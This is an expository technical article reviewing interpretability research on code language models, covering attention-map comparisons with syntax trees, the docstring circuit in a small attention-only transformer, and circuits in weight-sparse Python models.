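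These scores are for the best of the 144 heads in each model, so they don't describe attention in general. A baseline would also make them easier to interpret. In the example, two of the six pairs of non-neighbouring tokens are related, so a head that selected among the six at random would score 33%. For real programs, the baseline depends on the distance over which the head attends, because tokens close together are more likely to share a parent.

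In the same study, Wan and colleagues also trained a probe, a matrix that transforms the token vectors to make the squared distance between any two match the number of steps between their tokens in the tree. The rank correlation with the true distances was 0.60 for CodeBERT's starting vectors and 0.85 at layer 5, so the tokens alone account for a good part of the result, but the layers add to it. The probe worked best in the middle of the network, whereas the best-matching heads were near the end.

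### What a threshold of 0.3 leaves out

The score measures precision, the share of a head's strong links that match the tree. It doesn't measure recall, the share of the tree's links that the head covers. In `if x is None:`, the two related pairs allow four links, one in each direction per pair. The example head has two of them, so its recall is 50%.

A high threshold also limits recall, because the attention weights in a row sum to one and a token can therefore have at most three links above 0.3. In a call with ten arguments, each argument shares a parent with the nine others, so at least six of those nine links must fall below the threshold, whatever the head has learned.

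Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, calculated that the usual settings discard more than 99.5% of attention values. The average weight in a 200-token program is only 0.005, so most values are tiny under any settings, and discarding them matters less than the percentage suggests. They also found that recall was very low for all five models they checked at a threshold of 0.3, which is a more serious problem.

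They therefore chose the threshold using the F-score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 might give the example head five more links, two of them correct. Its precision would drop to 50%, but its recall would rise to 100% and its F-score from 57% to 67%. For most heads in the real models, 0.05 gave the highest F-score.

With this threshold, and with the best head in each layer chosen by F-score, the proportion of tree links in the attention maps of encoders such as CodeBERT fell in the deeper layers, where Wan and colleagues had found the strongest match. The two studies reached different conclusions about where the same model handles syntax because they selected different links and different heads.

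Anand and colleagues also make a second, weaker objection: a token is nearly always related to the next one on the line, so a head can reach high precision just by attending to its neighbour. In their analysis, the most precise head in layer 9 of CodeBERT mostly does this. But Wan and colleagues state in a footnote that they exclude neighbouring tokens. If their code follows the footnote, a head that attended only to the next token would score close to zero, so attention to neighbours can't explain the 67%.

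### Keywords and the names beside them

Anand and colleagues applied the new settings to 3,000 Python programs and to encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The best heads covered 30–40% of the tree's links and about half of the data-flow links, which join a variable to the variables its value comes from.

To find out which tree links were missing from the attention maps, Anand and colleagues separated identifiers, such as variable and function names, from syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. They counted the links that would have to be added to or deleted from an attention map to match a given set of tree links, and divided by the number of tokens. The result was 1.5 to 2 times as high for the complete tree as for the links between syntactic tokens alone. This suggests that the maps lacked links between syntactic tokens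 and identifiers, because including those links in the target should have lowered the count if the maps had contained them.

In one of the paper's examples, the code contains `if ignore is None`. The head with the best F-score in layer 9 of CodeBERT links `if` to `is`, but not to `ignore`. By the paper's definition, though, the complete tree should also contain links between two identifiers, such as `a` and `b` in `f(a, b)`. Some of the increase may come from those links.

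Anand and colleagues infer from this gap that the models can't work out which branch of a program will run, and they suggest that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers on code. Their evidence doesn't establish either claim, because they compare the tree with one head at a time, and another head in the same layer may contain the missing link. Or `is` may collect information from `ignore` and pass it to `if` one layer later. In a decoder, `if` can't attend to an `ignore` on its right, so a token after `if` has to combine the information from both.

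"Not encoded" is also too strong given their own analysis of the hidden vectors. They grouped vectors for pairs of a keyword and an identifier without training a classifier, then tested whether new pairs fell into the right group. In the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, this correctly identified 86% of the pairs that share a parent in the tree and 75% of those that don't. It was less accurate at recovering the exact distance in the tree, falling from 79% for pairs two steps apart to 49% for pairs six steps apart. The vectors therefore encoded much of the relation, even though the attention map of the best head didn't show it.

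The attention maps of the largest models had some of the worst overlap with the syntax tree. CodeGen, a decoder with 3.7 billion parameters, showed hardly any of these links in its deeper layers, although models of this size write better code than CodeBERT could. Anand and colleagues suspect that large models rely on memorised code and shortcuts. Overlap with a syntax tree could equally be a poor measure of what a large model can do, and the study included no intervention that would separate the two explanations.

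### Scaling the links by the vectors they carry

All these scores use plain attention weights. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, instead scaled CodeBERT's attention weights by vector length. As in BERT, the special tokens received the highest average weights but contributed less to the heads' output than identifiers did.

They then applied the precision score to 5,000 Python programs, once with the plain weights and once with the scaled vector lengths. These are the scores of the best head in each of six layers:

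| Layer | Attention weights | Scaled vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The scaled lengths match the tree better than the weights do in most layers, often by a wide margin, and the improvement starts early in the network. (For layer 10, Saad and Sharma report two conflicting pairs of numbers.) The size of the improvement is less certain. Saad and Sharma rescaled the lengths to lie between 0 and 1 and kept the threshold of 0.3, but unlike weights, the lengths in a row don't sum to one. The two kinds of map may therefore keep different numbers of links, and a map that keeps fewer, stronger links may gain precision for that reason alone. Comparing the top thousand links from each kind of map would have been fairer.

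### Running the model with simplified attention

Applying a threshold to a head's attention weights gives a simpler pattern. One can test whether the pattern is faithful by substituting it into the model and checking whether the predictions stay the same. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers they trained themselves.

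Friedman and colleagues began with sequences of brackets, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had two layers with one head each. The second-layer head gave most of its attention to the most recent bracket that was still open, which is the one to close next. The researchers replaced this head's attention weights with a pattern that put all the weight on the highest-scoring position. This hardly changed the predictions on new sequences with nesting depths seen in training. On deeper nesting, the original models were right about 75% of the time and the simplified ones did slightly better. In some of these cases, the original head gave the correct bracket the largest weight, so a reader looking only at the largest weight in the attention map would have expected a correct answer, but the head spread too much weight over other positions and the model chose wrongly.

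Friedman and colleagues trained models with four layers of four heads to predict the next character of real Java functions. The roughly 200,000 training functions had brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified the keys and queries from which a head computes its attention weights. Each key and query has 64 numbers. They found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in keys and queries across a sample of training code, discarded the rest, and let the head compute its weights from what remained. They did this for one head at a time and counted how often the model still made the same prediction in cases that the original model got right.

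Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen. It was not noticeably lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of human-written code help predict the type of bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was small for whitespace and keywords but larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function.

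One head in the last layer had attention like that of an induction head. When this head kept only its 16 main directions, the model still made its original prediction for repeated names in 75% of cases in Java, but in as few as 61% in an unseen language. The discarded directions evidently mattered more outside Java, so an explanation based on those 16 would fit Java fairly well but underestimate how well the head copies names in other languages.

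### Following routes back from the prediction

A single map covers one head in one layer, whereas a fact about a variable may pass through several heads on its way to the final position. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, connect the steps by working backwards from the prediction:

1. Run the model once, save its activations, and start with the vector at the final position after the last layer.
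2. Split this vector into the pieces whose sum it is. After an MLP layer, these are the MLP's output and the vector that was there before. After an attention layer, they are the earlier vector and one piece for each head and each position it read.
3. Score every piece by how close it is to the sum.
4. Keep the pieces that score above a threshold, and go to the vectors they came from.
5. Split those vectors in the same way, and continue down to the input tokens.

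If the pieces $z_1, \dots, z_m$ add up to $y$, the score of piece $z_j$ is

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{prox}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{prox}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{prox}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Here is an invented case with four pieces that sum to (4, 2):

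| Piece | Distance from (4, 2) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| (−1, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the algorithm would keep the first two pieces. Real vectors have many more pieces, so Ferrando and Voita use thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04.

In the program that sets `x = 7` and later reaches `assert x ==`, the algorithm might keep a piece that one head copied to `==` from the `x` just before it. It would then move to that `x`, one layer down, and find the piece that another head copied from the `7`. Either head's attention map would show only half of this path.

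Like vector length, this score doesn't show whether a piece favours one candidate token over another. The piece (−1, 0) in the last row of the table reduces the sum and gets an importance of zero, so a head that works by suppressing a wrong token may not appear in the route.

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on tasks in GPT-2 small for which earlier researchers had found circuits by patching. In one task, the model has to name the person who receives an object. The routes contained the known heads and several others that were active in almost every prompt. Most of these extra heads disappeared when they compared the routes with those for a contrasting prompt, as patching does. The method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, the search algorithm based on patching. It is faster because it skips the interventions, so a route is still a hypothesis about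 what the prediction depends on.

### Heads that respond to code

Because the method needs no paired prompts, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text and code. They averaged each head's importance in Llama 2-7B over 1,000 samples from each of several sources, including web pages, GitHub code, addition problems, and non-English sentences. Some heads that mattered little for web text became important for code, and these were different from the heads that became important for addition or for non-English text.

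Two other kinds of attention head mattered for text in general. Some carried information from the previous token. Others, in the lower layers, carried information from the earlier pieces of a split word to the later ones, which the network needs when the tokenizer divides a name such as `sortedLst`.

Ferrando and Voita examined what the code heads write by multiplying each head's value and output matrices, finding the main directions in which the product writes, and looking up the tokens closest to each direction. A head in layer 19 had one direction close to `return`, `Return` and `returns`, and another close to "function". A head in layer 17 had directions close to `userId` and `filename`, to "iOS" and "Xcode", and to "java" and "JVM".

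Such lists suggest that the heads supply vocabulary suited to software. The lists also include words like "Apple" and "iPhone", which would be as useful in a news article about phones as in a program. Neither the importance scores nor the word lists show that these heads follow program structure, and Ferrando and Voita didn't remove the heads to see whether code completion got worse.

### Sorting millions of maps from Java completions

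Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, 2026) used attention maps on a much larger scale and followed the analysis with an intervention. They studied three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. StarCoder2's developers disclose its training data, so Katzy and colleagues could choose Java files the models had not seen.

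They used a parser to find suitable places in these files, removed a piece of code, and had the model fill it in. The missing piece could be an identifier, a boolean, a number, a string, one of three kinds of operator, a closing bracket or the end of a line. For comparison, they also removed random stretches of code and fed the models random tokens. Every input was 256 tokens long. For each type of completion, they collected 10,000 examples, half of which the model completed correctly.

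A 15-billion-parameter model produces 1,920 attention maps for each prediction, too many to inspect by eye, so Katzy and colleagues trained a vision model, AP-MAE, on the maps as grey-scale images. They divided each map into squares of 32 by 32 weights, hid half of the squares, and trained AP-MAE to reconstruct them. They used the logarithms of the weights because a few tokens receive most of the attention and would otherwise dominate training. Without this step, the reconstructed squares were corrupted. AP-MAE trained on maps from the smallest StarCoder2 model also worked on the two larger ones, with an average error of 0.0071 on the smallest, 0.0078 on the middle one and 0.0095 on the largest.

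AP-MAE has to learn the regularities of attention maps to fill in their hidden squares, and its internal summary of a map describes the map's pattern. Katzy and colleagues grouped these summaries separately for each head. Maps in some groups had diagonals like those of induction heads, and maps in others had vertical stripes, where every position attends to the same few tokens. Square blocks also recurred, but not with random input, so they may depend on real structure in the code. Katzy and colleagues trained AP-MAE only on maps from correct predictions, so it may describe maps from incorrect predictions less well.

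Each prediction now came with a list of every head's pattern. A classifier used only this list to predict whether the model had completed the code correctly. It was right 55–60% of the time for identifiers, booleans and strings, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on random stretches of code. It did best on line endings, with just over 70% for the largest model. The maps therefore carry some information about errors, but very little for identifiers, where the model often has to find the right variable.

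### Removing a few heads and removing hundreds

Katzy and colleagues then used the classifier to choose which heads to set to zero. They ranked the heads by how strongly their patterns pointed to a correct or an incorrect completion, and tested each choice on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Removing a small number of heads increased the number of correct completions by up to 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points, for line endings in the largest model. The largest gain for strings was 112. But the model originally got half of these test cases wrong, so there were unusually many errors to correct. If the 271 came from repairing 300 errors and breaking 29 correct answers, for example, the same rates would improve a model that is normally right 80% of the time by less than 4 points.

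Removing too many heads made accuracy collapse. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened for strings after removing the 200 heads most strongly associated with correct answers, or the 100 most strongly associated with errors. For line endings, it happened after removing 400 and 200 heads, respectively. Beyond that point, the model got every answer wrong. Accuracy declined more gradually when the same number of heads were removed at random, so the classifier had picked out heads that matter more than most.

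Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so that removing a few heads ends the competition and removing many destroys the last working circuit. They say this needs more research. The unnatural vectors that zero ablation creates could also explain the collapse.

Removing a few heads improved accuracy whether their attention patterns pointed to errors or to correct answers. A head whose pattern accompanies correct completions can therefore still lower the model's accuracy. Attention maps are useful for choosing a few heads out of thousands for closer study, but only an intervention can show whether one of those heads helps the model choose the right token.

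## Recalling a function's argument names in a docstring

A docstring is the text at the top of a Python function that describes what the function does. By one convention, it lists the function's arguments on separate lines that start with `:param`. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced how a very small model recalls the next name in such a list. The model has four layers of eight attention heads, and no MLP layers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, retested the circuit with Heimersheim as a co-author. The following prompt is adapted from an example they print:

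```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """one line of summary

    :param state: river garden
    :param size: window paper
    :param
```

The next token should be `shape`. The argument names are random words of one token each, so the model can't have memorised the function.

Heimersheim and Janiak started with a simpler function, whose docstring listed the arguments from the first one on. The model chose the right name about 75% of the time, and it could have done so in at least three ways. It could look up which name follows `size` in the definition, count and give the third argument on the third `:param` line, or avoid names that already occur twice and take the earliest of the rest. Extra arguments at the front of the definition, here `files` and `obj`, make the three methods give different names. Counting now gives `obj` (or `state`, if `self` doesn't count),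 avoiding repeated names gives `files`, and only the lookup gives `shape`.

The model still predicted the right name in 56% of cases, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six names other than `self`. The logit difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong name averaged 0.5. A difference of that size makes the right name about 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Induction heads

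The best-known mechanism for continuing a repeated sequence is the induction head. Take the unfinished line `user.name = user.` and let each symbol be one token. The last dot has occurred before, and `name` came after it, so `name` is a good guess. Finding it takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position on its right. The vector at `name` now also records that a dot came before.
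2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final dot searches for a position with that record. It finds `name` and copies it, which raises the logit of `name`.

If $t_i$ is the token at the current position, the induction head attends to positions $j$ where

$$t_{j-1} = t_i$$

and copies $t_j$. A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at `name` would contain nothing about the token before it.

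Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) identify these heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if it helps the model repeat the sequence, which the model can't do from memorised word pairs. In every model they studied with more than one layer, these heads formed during a short period early in training, just as the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ablations suggest that the heads cause most of this improvement in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

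Plain induction predicts the wrong argument name in the docstring. The current token is `param`, and the tokens that followed it earlier are `state` and `size`, which the docstring has already described. Applying induction to `size` doesn't help either, because a comma follows it in the definition and a colon follows it in the docstring. The model has to find the last documented name, locate it in the definition, and skip the comma to reach the next name.

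### From the definition to the final position

Heimersheim and Janiak number layers and heads from zero, so 3.6 is the seventh head of the last layer. The main route runs as follows:

1. **Layer 0.** Head 0.2 records at the docstring's `size` that `param` came before it. Head 0.5 mostly converts each name's starting vector into another form, which later heads read along with the original.
2. **Layer 1.** Head 1.4 acts in two places. At the comma after `size` in the definition, it attends to `size` and writes that name into the comma's vector. At the final `param`, it works as an induction head, attends to `size` in the docstring, and writes the name there.
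3. **Layer 2.** Head 2.0 copies the information about `size` from the comma to `shape`. The vector at `shape` now holds its own name and a record of the name before it.
4. **Layer 3.** Heads 3.0 and 3.6, at the final position, search for the record of `size`. They find it at `shape` in the definition and copy `shape` to the final position.

The last step is a kind of induction, except that the record is of the previous name instead of the previous token, and the search uses a name that head 1.4 has just fetched instead of the current token. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the circuit-testing library AutoCircuit, lists the connections separately for queries, keys and values. For heads 3.0 and 3.6, head 1.4 supplies part of the query at the final position, and head 2.0 supplies part of the key at `shape`. Their values come from the starting vector of `shape` and head 0.5.

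### Following each name by patching

Heimersheim and Janiak found this route mainly by activation patching, on batches of 50 prompts. They patched activations from three kinds of corrupted prompt into clean runs. One kind replaced `shape` in the definition with a random word, another replaced `state` and `size` there, and the third replaced them in the docstring.

For each kind, they first patched the residual stream at every layer and position. The positions where this did the most damage show where the model holds the information it will use:

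| Name | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shape` in the definition | `shape` | `shape` | `shape` | final `param` |
| `size` in the definition | `size` | comma after `size` | `shape` | final `param` |
| `size` in the docstring | `size` | final `param` | final `param` | final `param` |

After layer 1, the model uses the vector at the comma and, to a smaller extent, the one at `size` in the definition. After layer 2, the vector at `size` still contains that name, but changing it no longer affects the answer. The name `state` matters little in the definition and not at all in the docstring, so the model relies almost entirely on the last documented name.

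Patching single heads then showed which ones move the information. Replacing `shape` affected the answer mainly through heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the final position. For these two heads, patching measures nearly the same thing as direct logit attribution, because no later component reads their output. Replacing the names in the definition also pointed to head 1.4 at the comma and head 2.0 at `shape`, while replacing those in the docstring pointed to head 1.4 at the final position.

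The heads' attention patterns suggest where this information comes from. Head 1.4 attends strongly from the comma to `size`, and head 2.0 from `shape` to the comma. Both spread some attention over the last few tokens, so Heimersheim and Janiak call them fuzzy previous-token heads. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to every name in the definition, but about twice as much to `shape` as to the others. They therefore copy a mixture of names with `shape` as the largest part, which fits the model's narrow margin.

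The evidence for head 0.2 is weaker. Its output at `size` depends on the `param` before it, and none of the three corrupted prompts changes that token. Heimersheim and Janiak had to run an extra experiment that replaced this `param`, then look for a layer 0 head with a suitable attention pattern. At one point they used `arg` as the replacement, which confused the results because the model treats `param` specially.

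### One head with two jobs

Head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head at the comma and as an induction head at `param`. To find out why, Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on sequences of three random words with the same special token before and after them. At the last token, an induction head would attend to the first word, and a previous-token head would attend to the third.

Head 1.4 attended to the first word when the special token was `param`. When the special token was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When it was an ordinary word such as `lemon`, the head attended only to the start token that opens every input, which probably means the head was inactive.

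The current token doesn't fully determine the behaviour, though. When an equals sign replaced the third word, the head acted as an induction head even at a comma. That could be useful for arguments with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token just before the comma is a value, not a name. Heimersheim and Janiak did not work out how the head switches. A label such as "induction head" may therefore be accurate at only some positions in a prompt.

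### How position enters

At the final `param`, head 1.4 could attend to either `state` or `size`, because both follow an earlier `param`. It attends much more to `size`, which comes later. The model adds a learned vector for each position to its input, but swapping these vectors between `state` and `size` hardly changed the head's attention, so they seem to explain little of this preference.

The order comes mostly from the causal mask, through head 0.4. This head gives nearly the same score to every token except the start token, which gets a higher one. As the mask lets later positions see more tokens, they have to divide their attention among more of them. If the start token's score is $s$ and every other score is zero, its weight at position $i$ is

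$$A_{i1} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + i - 1}$$

With an invented value of $e^s = 50$, the weight is 0.63 at position 31 and 0.56 at position 41. The output of head 0.4 therefore changes steadily along the prompt, and a later head can use it to tell which of two names comes later.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested this by swapping head 0.4's attention patterns between `state` and `size` in the docstring. Head 1.4 then attended more to `state`, reversing the original result. This reversal is stronger evidence than the shape of head 0.4's attention map because it shows that changing head 0.4's attention changes where head 1.4 attends.

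### Running the model on eight heads

In the final test, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their outputs on corrupted prompts. The eight were the seven above and head 1.2, which slightly reduces how much heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to names in the docstring.

| Heads kept | Correct name |
|---|---|
| Eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
| The same, plus 1.0 | 48% |
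| The same, plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads recover about two thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing. The eleven-head version is still missing a good part of the mechanism, even though its 58% accuracy makes it look complete. It leaves out heads 0.0 and 2.2, which lower the full model's accuracy, so it should be compared with the 72% that the full model reaches without them.

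This test checks a list of heads and leaves every connection between them in place, including those that the explanation doesn't mention. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for removing single connections. Conmy and colleagues later did this, using corrupted prompts with random names in both the definition and the docstring:

| Part of the model kept | Connections | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|
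| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| Only the connections in the explanation | 37 | −1.6 |
| Found by ACDC, using the logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |

A negative value means that, on average, some wrong name scored higher than the right one. So the 37 connections are far from enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, although 98 connections chosen by the ACDC search algorithm come close. When ACDC searched for a circuit of about the same size as the explanation, it found heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 again and added 1.0. That circuit also scored badly, at −1.7. The two methods agree on the main heads, and the gap in performance probably comes from many smaller contributions. ACDC missed heads 0.2 and 0.4, as the original patching did, because the corrupted prompts didn't change the information these heads supply.

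*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies three strict statistical tests to the docstring circuit. The circuit passed the minimality test, which looks for connections that matter no more than ones added at random. It failed the equivalence test, which requires the circuit and the full model to each do better on about half of the prompts. It also failed the independence test, which requires that, once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores be unrelated to the full model's. The scores were related, so information relevant to the task also travels outside the circuit.

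The exact scores depend on the method too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies that used patching, including this one, and found that no two tested their results in quite the same way. Small changes in what they removed and what they put in its place could change a circuit's score considerably, so the 42% is best read as the result of one test.

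### Ordinary docstrings and larger models

The circuit explains how the model handles prompts that Heimersheim and Janiak designed so that the other methods would fail. They are fairly sure that the model also counts lines to some degree, though less reliably. An ordinary docstring lists the arguments from the first one on, so counting and looking up the previous name give the same answer, and the study doesn't measure how much each contributes. It also doesn't explain how the model predicts that an argument name should come after `:param`, because every corrupted prompt kept the `:param` lines and changed only the names.

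All the main experiments used one template, with random one-token names. A name split into several tokens, such as `sortedLst`, would need further steps to collect the pieces and write them out one at a time. The model had similar accuracy on docstrings in Google's format, but Heimersheim and Janiak didn't trace how it completed them.

The model has only 32 attention heads and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It has no MLP layers, which made the circuit much easier to trace because attention heads had to perform every step after the input. The circuit needs only three layers of heads that build on each other, yet a similar three-layer model without MLPs couldn't do the task. Neel Nanda, who trained these models, suspects that the three-layer model had too little data or capacity. Three-layer models with MLPs could do the task, and Heimersheim and Janiak report some initial success in finding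 similar circuits in them.

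## Closing quotes, counting brackets and tracking a type in weight-sparse models

The docstring circuit consists of whole attention heads, and one of them does two different jobs. A more detailed explanation would follow single neurons and weights. That is hard in an ordinary transformer, where each neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They then traced three small tasks through these models, two of them down to individual entries of the residual stream.

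### Training with most weights at zero

The models are decoders similar to GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. The training data is Python code written by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The procedure also limits activations, though more mildly, to about one nonzero value in four.

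The method is a response to the superposition hypothesis, that an ordinary, dense network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few residual channels. This makes it harder for the network to spread one feature over many channels or to use more neurons for it than necessary.

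When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights constant and made more of them zero, the circuits got smaller but the model's predictions of code got worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits small.

### Pruning a model to one task

The study uses 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to choose between `in` and `:` depending on whether a line began with `for` or `while`. In another, it has to choose whether the code opens a file for reading or writing, depending on the file's name.

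For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. This part is made up of nodes, which are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a neuron, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm learns an on/off switch for every node, trained to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Nodes that are off are mean-ablated, meaning that each always outputs its average over the training data.

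Pruning stops at a loss of 0.15. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. Before measuring the loss, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the pruned model's logits, which are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

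Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the model, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

Most of these circuits are still large. In Gao and colleagues' plots, circuits average hundreds or thousands of edges across the tasks, depending on the model. The researchers chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand.

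### Copying the type of quote

The first task is to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it:

```python
print("Circuit sparsity
```

The tokenizer treats `("` as one token, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The information takes four steps:

1. The starting vectors distinguish the two opening tokens, with channel 207 for `("` and channel 205 for `('`.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron reads channel 207 and another reads channel 205. Together they write two facts. Channel 985 becomes positive at either kind of quote, so it signals that there is a quote here. Channel 460 becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single one, so it holds the type.
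3. In layer 10, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query at the final position is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the type into channel 83 at the final position.
4. A positive number in channel 83 favours `")`, and a negative one favours `')`.

This uses 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to list:

| Step | Nodes | Edges |
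|---|---|---|
| The MLP reads channels 205 and 207 | 2 reads, 2 neurons | 2 |
| Each neuron writes to channels 460 and 985 | 2 writes | 4 |
| The head reads channels 460 and 985 | 2 reads, 1 key entry, 1 value entry | 2 |
| The head writes to channel 83 | 1 query entry, 1 write | 1 |

The query is constant, so it needs no incoming edge. In this circuit, one number determines where the head attends and another determines what it copies. Reversing the sign of channel 460 at the quote would make the head copy the wrong quote type without changing its attention.

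Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on ordinary training code. Throughout that code, the head's output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this node as an especially clear case, and other nodes have less clear meanings. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant reproduces most but not all of the query's effect.

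The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value entry have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. The others may matter in longer programs. Nothing in the nine edges makes the head attend more to the latest opening quote than to one from an earlier string, because channel 985 records only that a token is a quote. A program with several strings of different quote types seems to need more than these nine edges.

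### Measuring depth with an average

The second task is to close a list of numbers with `]` if it is flat, as in `[5, 3`, or with `]]` if it is nested, as in `[[5, 3`. Gao and colleagues studied it in a different sparse model and are "reasonably confident" of the mechanism.

The starting vector of `[` activates three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into a single value entry that signals an opening bracket. Its query is almost zero and its keys are the same everywhere, so every position gets the same score and therefore the same weight. The head can't add up the brackets, because attention weights sum to one. It can only average:

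$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens so far, $k$ is the number of opening brackets among them, and we take $v_j$ to be 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. The head writes this average to channel 1249.

A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses channel 1249 as its query, and it has an attention sink, a learned extra score $s$ that takes up attention without contributing any value. The weight left for actual tokens is

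$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

Suppose the sink's score is 10 and 40 other tokens have equal scores. If each token scores 3, together they get about 4% of the attention weight. If each scores 10, they get 98%. A moderate rise in the query can therefore switch the head from almost no output to almost full output. When it is on, the head writes to channel 1079, which favours `]]`.

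This simplified description leaves out the attention heads in layer 3, which repeat and amplify the average, and the last MLP layer, which processes the result further. Gao and colleagues removed both and rescaled the remaining nodes to compensate. To check that layer 3 is redundant, they replaced its output to channel 1249 with a fixed multiple of the layer 2 signal plus a constant. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed that output, so the replacement preserves most of the effect. The simplified circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found this circuit without starting from the task.

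### Long lists and distracting comments

An average of opening brackets is a poor measure of depth, and the formula predicts two ways to make the model fail. Adding tokens increases $n$ and lowers the signal, even when the depth stays the same. An opening bracket earlier in the file increases $k$, even if it isn't part of the list.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the list comes after 20 tokens of other code, each number, comma and bracket is one token, and the second head chooses `]]` when the average is above 0.05.

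| Input | $k$ | $n$ | Average | Choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of 4 numbers | 1 | 28 | 0.036 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list of 4 numbers | 2 | 29 | 0.069 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Nested list of 30 numbers | 2 | 81 | 0.025 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list of 4 numbers after a 6-token comment containing `[` | 2 | 34 | 0.059 | `]]` | `]` |

The nested list falls below the threshold at its tenth number. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one.

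Both failures occurred in the real model. Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of five numbers, and the model closed the list with `]]`. They also tested the complete model on nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the signal in channel 1249 shrank and the probability of `]]` fell with it, until `]` became more likely than `]]`. Because this test used the complete model, pruning did not cause the failure.

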